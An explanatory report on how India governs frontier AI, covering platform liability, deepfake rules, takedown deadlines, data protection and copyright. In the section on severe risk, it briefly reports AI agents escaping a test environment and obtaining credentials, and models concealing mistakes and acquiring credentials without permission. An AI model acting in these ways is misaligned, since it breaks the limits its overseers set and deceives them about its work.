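# India's approach to governing frontier AI and the place of safety in it

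## What is frontier AI, and who governs it in India?

India has no law specific to artificial intelligence (AI). The central government relies instead on general statutes about electronic communication, personal data and consumer protection, on the regulators of industries such as banking, and on a voluntary national framework, the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published on 5 November 2025. It also funds computing power, datasets, Indian models, training and safety work through the IndiaAI Mission, which the Union Cabinet approved in March 2024. This arrangement may change. On 23 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, said that the risks of AI now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

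### Frontier AI and the people who build, use and test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions without separate training for each task. An agent is a model that can take actions such as browsing the web, running programs or sending messages. Because the most capable models change as the technology improves, a rule that names particular models or sets a fixed threshold of computing power soon becomes outdated.

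The developer of a model is the organisation that trains it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or service. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, does both. A Mumbai bank that builds a customer assistant on one of OpenAI's models is only a deployer. The difference matters in India because the developer is usually abroad, while the deployer is usually within reach of an Indian regulator. Indian law does not yet clearly distinguish the two. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that MeitY appointed, call for Parliament to amend the Information Technology Act 2000 (IT Act) to define who counts as a developer and who counts as a deployer.

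An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Testers may want to know what the model can do (for example, find an exploitable flaw in banking software), what it tends to do when left to itself, or how well its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Results on one of these questions may not predict results on another. A model that can write malware may refuse every direct request for it, but still comply when a user splits the request into pieces or writes it in a language that the developer barely tested.

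A safety institute is a public body that carries out AI safety evaluations and research. Britain set up the first in November 2023. The IndiaAI Safety Institute dates from 2025. In the foreword to the Guidelines, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, describes its work as research, draft standards and safety testing. The drafting committee leaves enforcement to each sector's regulators.

### Present harm and severe risk

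Present harm is harm that AI already causes people. For example, someone might use an image generator to put a real woman's face into sexual footage. The committee names women and children as the groups most in need of protection. An employer might also use a model to screen job applicants on inaccurate data, and a qualified person is denied a job without learning why.

Severe risk is possible large-scale harm from advanced capabilities. One example is a cyberattack on a power grid that a model plans or carries out. Another is loss of human control over an AI system, which has already happened on a small scale. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes AI agents that broke out of a closed test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and then obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September 2026 OpenAI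 disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, including concealing mistakes and acquiring credentials without permission. These incidents were not catastrophes, but the same conduct could be very hard to stop in a more capable system with access to something more important.

The line between present harm and severe risk is not always sharp. An AI-written phishing message that empties one pensioner's account is a present harm, while the same skill at a much higher level, used against the payments network that hundreds of millions of Indians rely on, would be a severe risk. The distinction still matters because the two call for different tools. Present harm has victims who can complain and cases from which a regulator can learn, and the police and courts can still do some good after the event. Severe risk may have few past cases or none, and action after the event may come too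 late. It calls for testing before release, tight security around the model, early reporting of near misses, and somebody with the authority to delay a launch. Rules on labelling deepfakes and tests for hacking skill therefore address different problems, and neither can replace the other.

The drafting committee's own list of risks mixes the two, covering malicious use, bias and failures of transparency as well as systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. The committee then asks for an Indian risk framework based on empirical evidence of harm, which a national database of AI incidents would supply. That standard is sensible for discrimination or fraud but awkward for severe risks, where the aim is to act before there is evidence of harm. The committee does, however, recommend human oversight and automatic circuit breakers to guard against loss of control.

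### A very large user and a small builder

India's importance in AI comes from how many people there use it. On 18 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) put the number of weekly ChatGPT users in India at more than 100 million, or about one Indian in fourteen. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026) reported that India then ranked second to the United States. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, told The Economic Times that India ranked first by November and that its audience had doubled since January. Singh gave neither the January figure nor a current one, so "200 million" would be a guess. All of these numbers come from OpenAI and cover only ChatGPT.

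Figures for AI use at work are less reliable. *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (Krishnan, 2025) cites a Boston Consulting Group finding that 92% of Indian employees in customer service, operations and production use AI in their jobs, against a global average of 72%. Most people in India work on farms or in informal jobs, so the figure is very unlikely to describe the whole workforce. It probably describes the staff of larger firms. Developers also use AI, and OpenAI counts India among its top five countries for its programming interface, which other companies use to build its models into their own products.

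Most of this use runs on foreign models. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". Domestic development is small in scale. By the end of August 2025, the IndiaAI Mission was backing four start-ups, in a first phase, to build "sovereign" models, the government's term for models under Indian control.

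People draw opposite conclusions from this position. Mangalwedhe would keep rules for models voluntary and make rules for their use binding in hiring, credit, insurance and public services, at least until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a system causes systemic harm in India. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a testing specialist at the firm AiEnsured, wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and hold back an unsafe release. He points out that India imports a foreign model's faults along with the model, and that tests done elsewhere may be a poor guide to how it handles Indian accents, caste or religion. They disagree about whether a country that mostly buys its models can leave their safety to the seller. Rules on deployers can do a good deal to reduce bias, but they work less well against a dangerous capability inside the model, because the deployer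 did not put it there and may have no way to find it.

### Who decides

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads AI governance in India. It drafts the rules for online services and runs the IndiaAI Mission, and the committee described it as responsible for both the adoption and the regulation of AI. The committee also acknowledged that India has no single regulator for emerging technologies, and proposed a new inter-agency body, the AI Governance Group, to coordinate the other agencies.

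Two other central bodies shape policy without power over companies. The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, counsels the government on science and technology, and it was Sood who unveiled the Guidelines, with "Do No Harm" as their guiding principle, according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, started the national discussion several years earlier. Its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of June 2018 carried the slogan "AI for All" and chose five fields for public effort: healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. In February 2021 NITI Aayog added seven principles for responsible AI:

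- safety and reliability
- equality
- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- privacy and security
- transparency
- accountability
- protection and reinforcement of positive human values

Both documents came out before ChatGPT. NITI Aayog mostly considered present harms, such as an automated welfare system wrongly excluding a claimant, and used "safety" mainly to mean that a system should work as intended.

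Several agencies are responsible for security. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) responds to cyber incidents and issues warnings. It can also give binding directions. Since 2022, it has required companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government backgrounder, lists two other bodies alongside CERT-In, one that protects critical infrastructure and one that coordinates work against cybercrime. The Data Protection Board enforces the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act), the general law on personal data.

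Sector regulators each supervise one industry. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) covers banks, the Securities and Exchange Board of India covers the stock markets, and a third authority covers insurance. They have inspectors, can withdraw licences, and have long experience with the firms they supervise. The RBI has also influenced policy beyond its own field, since MeitY's committee adapted its seven principles from an RBI committee's August 2025 report.

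The committee's general approach is to govern applications of AI through these regulators and to leave the underlying technology alone. So the RBI can tell a bank how to use a model but has no authority over how a developer in California tested that model. Most present harms therefore fall within some agency's remit. A severe risk that begins in the model itself does not clearly fall within any, because MeitY writes policy and CERT-In mostly responds after something has gone wrong.

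Parliament and the courts stand above all these bodies. Only Parliament can create new offences, regulators and penalties by statute, and it has not passed an AI law. The Supreme Court and the state High Courts interpret existing statutes and can strike down laws and government rules, including MeitY's.

### What binds a company

An Act has the greatest force. Both houses of Parliament pass it, the President assents, and it binds everyone it covers once the government brings it into force. Bringing an Act into force can take years. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, but the government began to bring it into force only in November 2025. The courts can strike down any part of an Act that violates the Constitution, as the Supreme Court did in 2015 with a section of the IT Act that made offensive online messages a crime. According to the law firm AZB & Partners (2025), the statutes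 that matter most for AI are the IT Act, the DPDP Act, the Consumer Protection Act 2019 and the Copyright Act 1957.

A ministry writes rules under a power granted by an Act, publishes them in the official gazette and lays them before Parliament. The rules are as binding as the Act but must stay within its limits. MeitY can amend rules without waiting for a new Act, which helps explain why it dealt with AI-generated content in February 2026 by amending its IT Rules of 2021. But courts can strike rules down, as the Bombay High Court did in September 2024 with an earlier amendment that would have let a government unit mark online statements about the government's business as false.

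An advisory is a letter in which a ministry tells companies how it interprets their legal duties. MeitY used this form for generative AI in March 2024. An advisory does not go through the rule-making procedure and creates no new duty, so a company can dispute the ministry's interpretation in court. Few will want to, because an online platform is immune from liability for what its users post only while it meets certain legal duties, and if it ignores an advisory, others could argue that it has lost that immunity.

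The guidelines MeitY published in 2025 are not legally binding. The lawyer Pawan Duggal told Krishnan that companies face no legal consequences for ignoring them. Amal Mohanty, one of their lead authors, defends this choice, arguing that self-regulation gives developers more freedom to innovate while they manage the risks. Voluntary terms can become binding later if a public buyer writes them into a contract, and the committee expects sector regulators to turn some of them into requirements. Some documents called "guidelines" are binding, such as those the RBI can issue to banks under its statutory powers.

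### Chronology, 2018 to 2026

- June 2018: NITI Aayog publishes the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence.
- February 2021: NITI Aayog publishes its principles for responsible AI.
- August 2023: Parliament adopts the DPDP Act.
- March 2024: The Cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission, and MeitY issues advisories on generative AI.
- January 2025: The government announces the IndiaAI Safety Institute.
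- 5 November 2025: MeitY publishes the Guidelines.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- 8 October 2026: Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).
- 23 October 2026: Vaishnaw says that AI's risks now warrant a law.
- 6 December 2026: The paper is still delayed, and MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

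## How has India used platform liability to regulate generative AI?

India regulates generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video on request, most firmly through the IT Act, a statute written for websites and telecom companies. Section 79 of the Act protects platforms from liability for their users' posts if they meet certain conditions, and MeitY can change how platforms behave by changing those conditions. It did so through advisories in 2023 and 2024, and through binding rules on deepfakes and other realistic synthetic media in February 2026.

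### How safe harbour works

Indian law calls a service an intermediary if it receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of someone else. Intermediaries include telecom operators, search engines, online marketplaces and social networks. If a user posts a defamatory video on YouTube, the user is liable, and section 79 gives Google, which only hosts the video, an immunity that lawyers call safe harbour.

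The immunity covers only other people's material. To qualify, a service must either only give access to a system that carries such material, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, and selecting or altering its contents. It must also exercise the "due diligence" the government prescribes, and promptly remove unlawful material once it has actual knowledge of it. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that actual knowledge comes only from a court order or an official notice, because no platform could judge the legality of millions of private requests to remove material.

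MeitY set out the due diligence in its IT Rules of 2021. Every intermediary must tell users what they may not post, act on official takedown notices and answer complaints. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India ("significant social media intermediaries") have extra duties, such as appointing a compliance officer who lives in India. An intermediary that breaks the rules loses safe harbour.

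That loss carries no fixed fine. A prosecutor or claimant still has to show that the company broke some other law, such as the ban on publishing sexually explicit material online. The seriousness of the threat therefore depends on the content and on how readily a court would hold the host liable for it. For a company that hosts hundreds of millions of posts, even a remote chance of liability for each one is a serious risk.

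### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a neighbour and the chatbot invents a criminal record. The user supplied only a question and the company's model wrote the answer, so it is hard to call the answer third-party material or to say that the company had no part in selecting its contents. On this reading, the company never had safe harbour, so MeitY cannot threaten to take it away. The company would face ordinary liability for what its model writes, which could be harsher, but the duties in the IT Rules would not bind it because they apply only to intermediaries.

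A company could reply that the user causes the output by writing the prompt, and that a model is a tool like a word processor. That argument is stronger for a translation service, which reworks the user's text, than for a chatbot that answers from its training. Many products also both host and generate content. For example, X hosts its users' posts, and its built-in chatbot, Grok, writes posts too.

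The government has declined to give a general answer on whether generative AI services count as intermediaries. In July 2026 it told Parliament that this depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). Officials have begun to apply the same reasoning to older businesses. In September, Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reported that the government doubted whether Meta is merely an intermediary for the advertisements it carries. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* propose updating the classification of platforms to fit AI companies. Until that happens, companies that offer generative models in India cannot be sure which obligations apply to them.

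### From deepfake notices to a permission requirement

MeitY first used safe harbour to regulate AI in response to deepfakes. After a fabricated video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread widely in early November 2023, the ministry sent the large social networks an advisory reminding them to find and remove such material within the time limits already in the IT Rules. A second advisory, on 26 December, told intermediaries to explain clearly to users what content the rules prohibit, according to a summary by the media law site IPRMENTLAW. Both advisories concerned content that platforms hosted, so they were well within the established use of section 79.

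In an advisory of 1 March 2024, India asked for the first time to approve AI models before their release. In February a user had asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and had posted the answer, which said that some experts had described Modi's policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, said that the answer broke the IT Rules. A week later MeitY issued the advisory, which told intermediaries and platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India.

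The permission requirement lasted two weeks. According to Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight*, start-ups protested that it would damage Indian innovation. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said on X that it was meant for large platforms and that start-ups were exempt. But the advisory was addressed to all intermediaries and platforms, so small companies had only the minister's post to rely on. MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March and reportedly sent the new version to eight of the largest services, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and the Indian network ShareChat.

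Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* and Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* list the main changes. The two texts compare as follows.

| Clause | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Explicit government permission, and a label warning that the output may be wrong | The label only |
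| Warning to users | A consent pop-up | A pop-up or an equivalent |
| Unlawful content | Platforms must not let users share content that breaks the IT Rules or the IT Act through AI | The same, extended to content that breaks any other law |
| Bias, discrimination and threats to elections | Platforms must not permit them | No change |
| Synthetic content that could mislead | A label or permanent metadata that can identify the first originator | A label or permanent metadata that can identify a user who alters the content |
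| Reporting to MeitY | A report on action taken, within 15 days | No report |

The ministry thus gave up its control over release and its only means of checking compliance, but kept nearly all the duties about content and slightly widened one. The December 2023 advisory also stayed in place, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2024) interpreted the change as a return to self-regulation. That is a fair account of how MeitY treated models, but it fits less well with the clauses on bias and elections, in which MeitY told platforms to prevent outcomes that no developer knew how to rule out.

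Critics also doubted that MeitY had the authority to require permission. The IT Act allows the government to make rules on intermediaries' due diligence and to order the blocking of particular content, but it does not mention licensing software before release. An advisory could not add such a requirement, since it creates no new duties. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports concerns about the advisories' scope and legality.

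Chandrasekhar defended the advisory as advice about duties that platforms already had. He argued that a company could not excuse unlawful content by calling its model unreliable, and that seeking permission and warning users would act as insurance against consumer lawsuits. This is a reasonable case for the warning label, but it does not supply a legal basis for requiring permission, since a duty to keep unlawful content off a platform does not imply a duty to ask the state before launching a product.

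The permission clause would have done little for safety. MeitY did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable", and every large language model makes mistakes, so the clause could have covered all of them or none. It set no test for models and named no body to carry one out. An official deciding on an application could have relied only on the company's own account and the political risk of an embarrassing answer.

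### The rules on synthetic content

MeitY next used its formal rule-making power. On 22 October 2025 it published for comment a draft amendment to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information". In January 2026, users of X used Grok to undress women in photographs. MeitY wrote to X on 2 January, gave it 72 hours to report the action it had taken, and warned that it could lose its safe harbour. The ministry issued the final amendment on 10 February, and it took effect on 20 February.

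MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) dealt mainly with disclosure. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) compares the draft with the final version in detail and shows that the final version covers less but imposes stricter requirements.

| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final, February 2026 |
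|---|---|---|
| Definition | Any information, including text, that a computer creates or alters so that it reasonably appears authentic | Only audio and visual content that appears real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine |
| Exclusions | None | Routine editing, good-faith documents and teaching materials, and aids such as translation |
| Unlawful synthetic content | No separate duty to prevent it | Services must use reasonable technical measures to stop users making or sharing it |
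| Visible label | At least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of the audio | A "prominent" label, with no fixed size |
| Metadata | An alternative to the label, if displayed | Permanent metadata as well as the label, where technically feasible |
| User declarations | Large social networks ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check the answer and label it | Essentially the same |
| Takedown times | No change | Much shorter |

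The narrower definition responds to the complaint that the draft's labelling rules were too broad. Under the draft, an email polished by a chatbot might have needed a label, and a ten-minute recording in a synthetic voice would have needed a disclosure throughout its first minute. *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns*, by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, warned that people who see labels everywhere stop noticing them. It suggested visible labels for high-risk content and machine-readable marks for the rest. MeitY instead removed most harmless content from the definition, and requires both a visible label and, where feasible, metadata on whatever remains.

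Under the new duty of prevention, an image generator has to refuse some requests that the draft would have allowed it to fulfil with a label. The prohibited categories cover child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, false documents, content about making or obtaining explosives and weapons, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. The duties apply to "intermediaries" that offer tools for creating synthetic content. The rules therefore treat image generators as intermediaries, although the government later left open in Parliament whether they are. If a court decided that an image generator is not an intermediary, these duties would no longer bind it.

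MeitY introduced the shorter deadlines only in the final version, so companies had no chance to comment on them in the consultation. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, on a government information portal, sets out the new limits, which apply to all content, synthetic or not:

- Court order or official notice to remove content: 3 hours, down from 36.
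- Complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images: 2 hours, down from 24.
- Complaint asking for removal of other content that the rules prohibit: 36 hours, down from 72.
- Any other complaint: 7 days, down from 15.

American companies found these limits extremely hard to meet. AMCHAM India's *Trust, Traceability and Transparency* (2026), from the American Chamber of Commerce in India, welcomed the amendment overall but argued that the two-hour and three-hour limits require trained staff around the clock, which smaller platforms do not have. It asked for longer limits for smaller services and lower-risk content, and for protection for companies that try in good faith to comply but fail. The chamber represents the companies that would bear the cost of compliance, but its point about size is sound. Some duties apply only to large social networks, but otherwise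 a start-up with ten employees has the same three hours as Meta.

The three-hour deadline also encourages platforms to remove lawful speech. The amendment protects a platform that removes content in compliance with the rules, while one that leaves unlawful content up may lose its immunity. A cautious company will therefore remove a satirical video first and may never reconsider it. But the old 24-hour limit offered little help to a woman whose face appeared in a sexual deepfake, because most of the damage may be done within a day.

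### Takedown notices and the force of advisories

The three-hour limit matters more because many officials can trigger it. Under section 69A of the IT Act, the central government can order content blocked on specified grounds, such as national security, through a procedure that includes committee review. Officials can also send notices under section 79, which cover any unlawful content, through an online portal called SAHYOG. In May 2026, for example, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its Joint Secretary for films to issue these notices.

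X challenged this second route in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that section 79 only describes when a platform loses its immunity and gives nobody the power to order a removal, so officials who relied on it were avoiding the safeguards of section 69A. The court dismissed the case on 24 September 2025, and X said it would appeal. A month later MeitY amended the rules, with effect from 15 November 2025. Only senior officers can now issue these notices, and they must state the legal basis and identify the content. The notices must also be reviewed every month, but the review is internal to the government. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, predicted the notices would become "the primary censorship tool" because they are quick and involve no hearing.

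In March 2026 MeitY proposed a rule 3(4) that would make compliance with its written advisories, clarifications, codes of practice and guidelines part of due diligence under section 79 (*Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments*, 2026). Before the proposal, no rule tied compliance with an advisory to safe harbour, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). The ministry described the change as "clarificatory and procedural" and allowed 15 days for comments.

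According to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the rule would give MeitY a sweeping power to issue binding instruments. The draft would limit that power by requiring each instrument to identify its legal basis and whom it covers, stay consistent with the Act and relate to a duty already in that part of the rules. A repeat of the 1 March 2024 permission requirement ought therefore to fail, because the rules do not oblige a company to seek approval for a model. But a company would have to go to court to establish that, and would risk its immunity while it waited. The foundation is right that the change would be substantial, however MeitY described it.

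The proposal was still pending in late August 2026, when an official said that MeitY might bring rule 3(4) into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Meanwhile, the ministry kept issuing advisories. In October, during a period of protests, it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reported. On 2 December, it asked platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users, along with the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). Sharing this information would help users contest wrongful removals. The two advisories show why a general power to make such letters binding is hard to judge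 in advance, since the government could use it both to protect users' rights and to put pressure on political speech.

### A deepfake, from the tool to the takedown

Suppose a man in Pune uses an online video generator to put a former colleague's face into sexual footage and posts the result on a large social network at 8 p.m.

Before the video is made, the company behind the generator must already remind its users at least once every three months of the penalties for misuse, and have reasonable technical measures to stop them from making intimate images of people without consent. It should therefore refuse the man's request. Labelling the video would not be enough, since labels are for permitted content. If the filter fails and the company later learns of the video, it must act "expeditiously", which may mean disabling the video, suspending the man's account and preserving the evidence.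 The rules do not set a deadline in hours for this general duty.

India's rules require a social network to ask users whether a video they upload is synthetic, and to check the answer by reasonable technical means before publishing the video. The check is probably the weakest step. Tattle (2025), an Indian group that builds tools against online abuse, told MeitY during the consultation that detection models perform poorly on low-quality manipulations and unfamiliar real-world images, and that audio detectors did badly on real samples. It concluded that large platforms could not meet the duties in the draft rules. The government has introduced its own detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), but platforms are still responsible for checking uploads. A platform that fails to detect a synthetic video has not necessarily broken the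 rules, which require only reasonable measures, but it does break them if it knowingly allows the video or fails to act on it.

If the woman shown in the video, or someone acting for her, complains, the network has two hours to remove it. If a stranger reports it, the limit is 36 hours. If the police obtain an official notice, the network has a separate deadline of three hours from receiving it. If the network rejects or ignores her complaint, she can appeal within 30 days to a government-appointed committee. She may also learn who made the video, since the rules provide for disclosing a violator's identity to the victim where the law requires it.

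The man who made the video was already liable, since, as Tattle pointed out, existing criminal law covers sexual harassment, impersonation and the transmission of explicit material. The 2026 rules give the victim a faster remedy and place duties on companies, which she can find even when she cannot find him. But she has to complain separately to every other service where the video appears. If the man made it on his own laptop with a freely downloadable model, no company controlled his use of the tool, and the duties begin only when he uploads the file. If he used a simple app built on another company's model, the developer of that model may have no duty under these rules.

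### Where platform liability stops

India's use of platform liability depends on there being an output that somebody can see, complain about and remove. This works for deepfakes and similar present harms because officials do not need to understand how a model works, and they can act against a platform with staff in India even if the developer has none there.

India's platform liability rules mostly do not cover severe risks from AI. The rules on synthetic content exclude text unless it amounts to a false document or record, though much of the danger would come from text. A realistic generated video about preparing explosives can fall into a prohibited category, but a chatbot's written instructions for the same task do not count as "synthetically generated information". Other laws may punish the person who uses the instructions, and the general ban on unlawful content may apply if the chatbot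 counts as an intermediary. An agent that steals credentials or finds a flaw in a payment system may publish nothing, so there would be no post to label or take down.

The duty to block prohibited content has a limited effect on system design, because a company must build safeguards to meet it. But the rules do not require companies to evaluate those safeguards before release or report the results to MeitY. A developer could also satisfy every rule by filtering what users see, even as the underlying model became better at hacking. MeitY tried to intervene before release only once, through the permission clause of March 2024, which it dropped after two weeks and never linked to a test of what a model can do.

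## What may developers train on under Indian data and copyright law?

Two Indian laws govern the material that developers train models on. The DPDP Act covers digital information about identifiable people, and the Copyright Act covers original writing, pictures, music and film. Once the DPDP Act is fully in force, a developer may train on what people have published about themselves but will need consent for most other personal data. Copyright law has no exception specifically for AI training, and the government has not decided whether developers should pay for the works they use.

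### What the DPDP Act requires, and from when

The Act takes effect in three stages, set out in India Code's official text, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). The definitions and the sections creating the Data Protection Board came into force on 13 November 2025, the date of MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). Registration of consent managers, firms through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. Almost everything that matters to AI developers, including the consent requirement, people's rights and the penalties, starts on 13 May 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. Until then, rules from 2011 protect only "sensitive" data such as medical records, as MeitY told Parliament in *Accountability and Audit Mechanisms for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

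From May 2027, an organisation may process personal data only with consent or for a "legitimate use" that the Act lists. Consent must be specific, informed and unconditional, and the person must give it through a clear action. Consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. A notice must explain what data the organisation wants and why, and withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. The legitimate uses include medical emergencies, certain employment purposes and state benefits, but not AI training. The Act also has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" ground in European law, which some developers rely on to train without asking each person.

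Training abroad does not necessarily avoid these duties. The Act covers processing outside India if it is connected with offering people in India goods or services, such as a chatbot.

The requirement of a specific purpose is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may later write poems, screen job applicants or answer medical questions. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list the compatibility of purpose limits with modern AI as an unresolved question.

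### Large companies, the state and the Board

Under the Act, a data fiduciary is an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The government can designate one as a "significant data fiduciary" because of the volume and sensitivity of its data, or the risk to people's rights, elections or national security. A significant data fiduciary must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor. Every 12 months it must carry out an impact assessment and an audit, and report the main findings to the Board, according to SGCMS's *Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDPA) Rules, 2025*.

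The Rules add a duty to check that technical measures, including algorithmic software, are unlikely to endanger people's rights. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a test of an AI system. But the duty applies to software that handles personal data, and the rights it most clearly covers are those in the Act, such as access, correction and erasure. A company might meet it by showing that its chatbot does not leak customer records, without testing whether the chatbot can help someone write malware.

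The state has much more freedom, because the central government can exempt any of its agencies from the whole Act on grounds such as security and public order. An exempt agency could train a model on personal data without consent or any supervision by the Board. The government can also exempt chosen start-ups from several duties, including notice and the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries. During the Act's first five years, it can exempt any class of organisation from any provision for a period it specifies.

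The central government appoints the Board's members for renewable two-year terms, although the Act requires the Board to work independently. The Board can investigate after a complaint, a report of a data breach, a government reference or a court direction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*, it cannot issue guidance or regulations. So a developer unsure whether its training counts as research cannot get general guidance from the Board.

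The maximum fines depend on the breach:

- Failure to take reasonable security measures: ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees).
- Failure to report a data breach, or breach of the duties on children's data: ₹200 crore each.
- Breach of a significant data fiduciary's extra duties: ₹150 crore.
- Most other breaches, including training without a required consent: ₹50 crore.

The last figure is between five and six million dollars, which would hardly deter a leading developer. After two or more fines, the Board can advise the government to block a company's service in India, which is a more serious threat. The fines go to the state, and when the main duties begin, the Act will repeal the section of the IT Act that lets people claim compensation for careless handling of sensitive data.

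### A public post, a chatbot conversation and a hospital record

If a woman in Chennai writes a public post about her divorce, a developer may scrape it for training without her consent, because the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. She cannot use the Act to have the post erased either. But the post also describes her former husband, who did not publish anything, so the exemption does not cover his data unless a law required her to publish it. A developer that collects billions of posts has no practical way to separate what people wrote about themselves from what others wrote about them.

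The scope of the exemption is uncertain in other ways. The Act's definition of "data principal", the person whom data concerns, includes a child's parents, so photographs of a child that a parent posts publicly may also be exempt. The Act does not specify what happens when someone deletes a post after a developer has copied it. The drafting committee treated the scope of this exemption as an open question too.

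A chatbot conversation is different because the user has not made it public. If she describes symptoms of depression, the company may process her message to answer it, since she supplied it for that purpose. Training is a second purpose and needs its own consent. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for access to a user's contact list. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the list, because the service does not need it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company probably cannot make training a condition of using the chatbot. A training setting switched on by default would also fail the requirement that the user consent through a clear action. For users under 18, the company needs a parent's verifiable consent.

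If the user later withdraws consent, the company must stop using the conversation and erase it. The company can delete the transcript, but a model already trained on it may still reflect its contents. The iSPIRT Foundation, an Indian technology think tank, explains in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* that training spreads one record's influence across billions of numerical parameters, and that removing it reliably means retraining the model at a cost of millions of dollars. The Act does not specify whether those parameters count as personal data. If a model can repeat the user's message word for word, the company would struggle to argue that it has erased the message.

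The third case is a hospital record. A patient who agrees to a chest scan has consented to treatment, so a hospital normally needs fresh consent to train a diagnostic model on the scan. The main exception is for processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, provided that nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the work meets standards set in the Rules. A university study of tuberculosis should qualify, but a company developing a commercial product is less certain to, because the Act does not define research. Health data will also lose its special status in May 2027, when the Act replaces the 2011 rules, because the Act does not put health data in a separate category from other personal data.

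### Training on records without handing them over

For hospitals and banks, the government has proposed the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training, a leading example of the "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into technical systems. S. Krishnan of MeitY unveiled a draft handbook, prepared with iSPIRT, on 30 October 2026. According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), the handbook describes a "data deadlock" in which institutions hold useful records but see more risk than benefit in sharing them. It also warns that removing names is not enough, because someone may still be able to identify people from the remaining data.

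An earlier form of DEPA, in use since 2021, lets a person send her own bank records to a lender. The new version is for bulk datasets from which institutions have removed identifying details. Suppose a start-up wants to train a model to detect tuberculosis using scans from three hospitals. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. The hospitals remove identifying details and describe their datasets on a data exchange platform, where the start-up can find them.
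2. The hospitals and the start-up sign an electronic contract that software can read and enforce. It sets the permitted purpose, the privacy safeguards and any payment.
3. The start-up sends its training program to a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment that can prove cryptographically which software it is running. The hospitals' data is processed there, and the start-up never sees the scans.
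4. The program trains the model with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to limit what the model can reveal about any one patient.
5. The start-up receives the trained model, and the system keeps a record of the permissions and data used.

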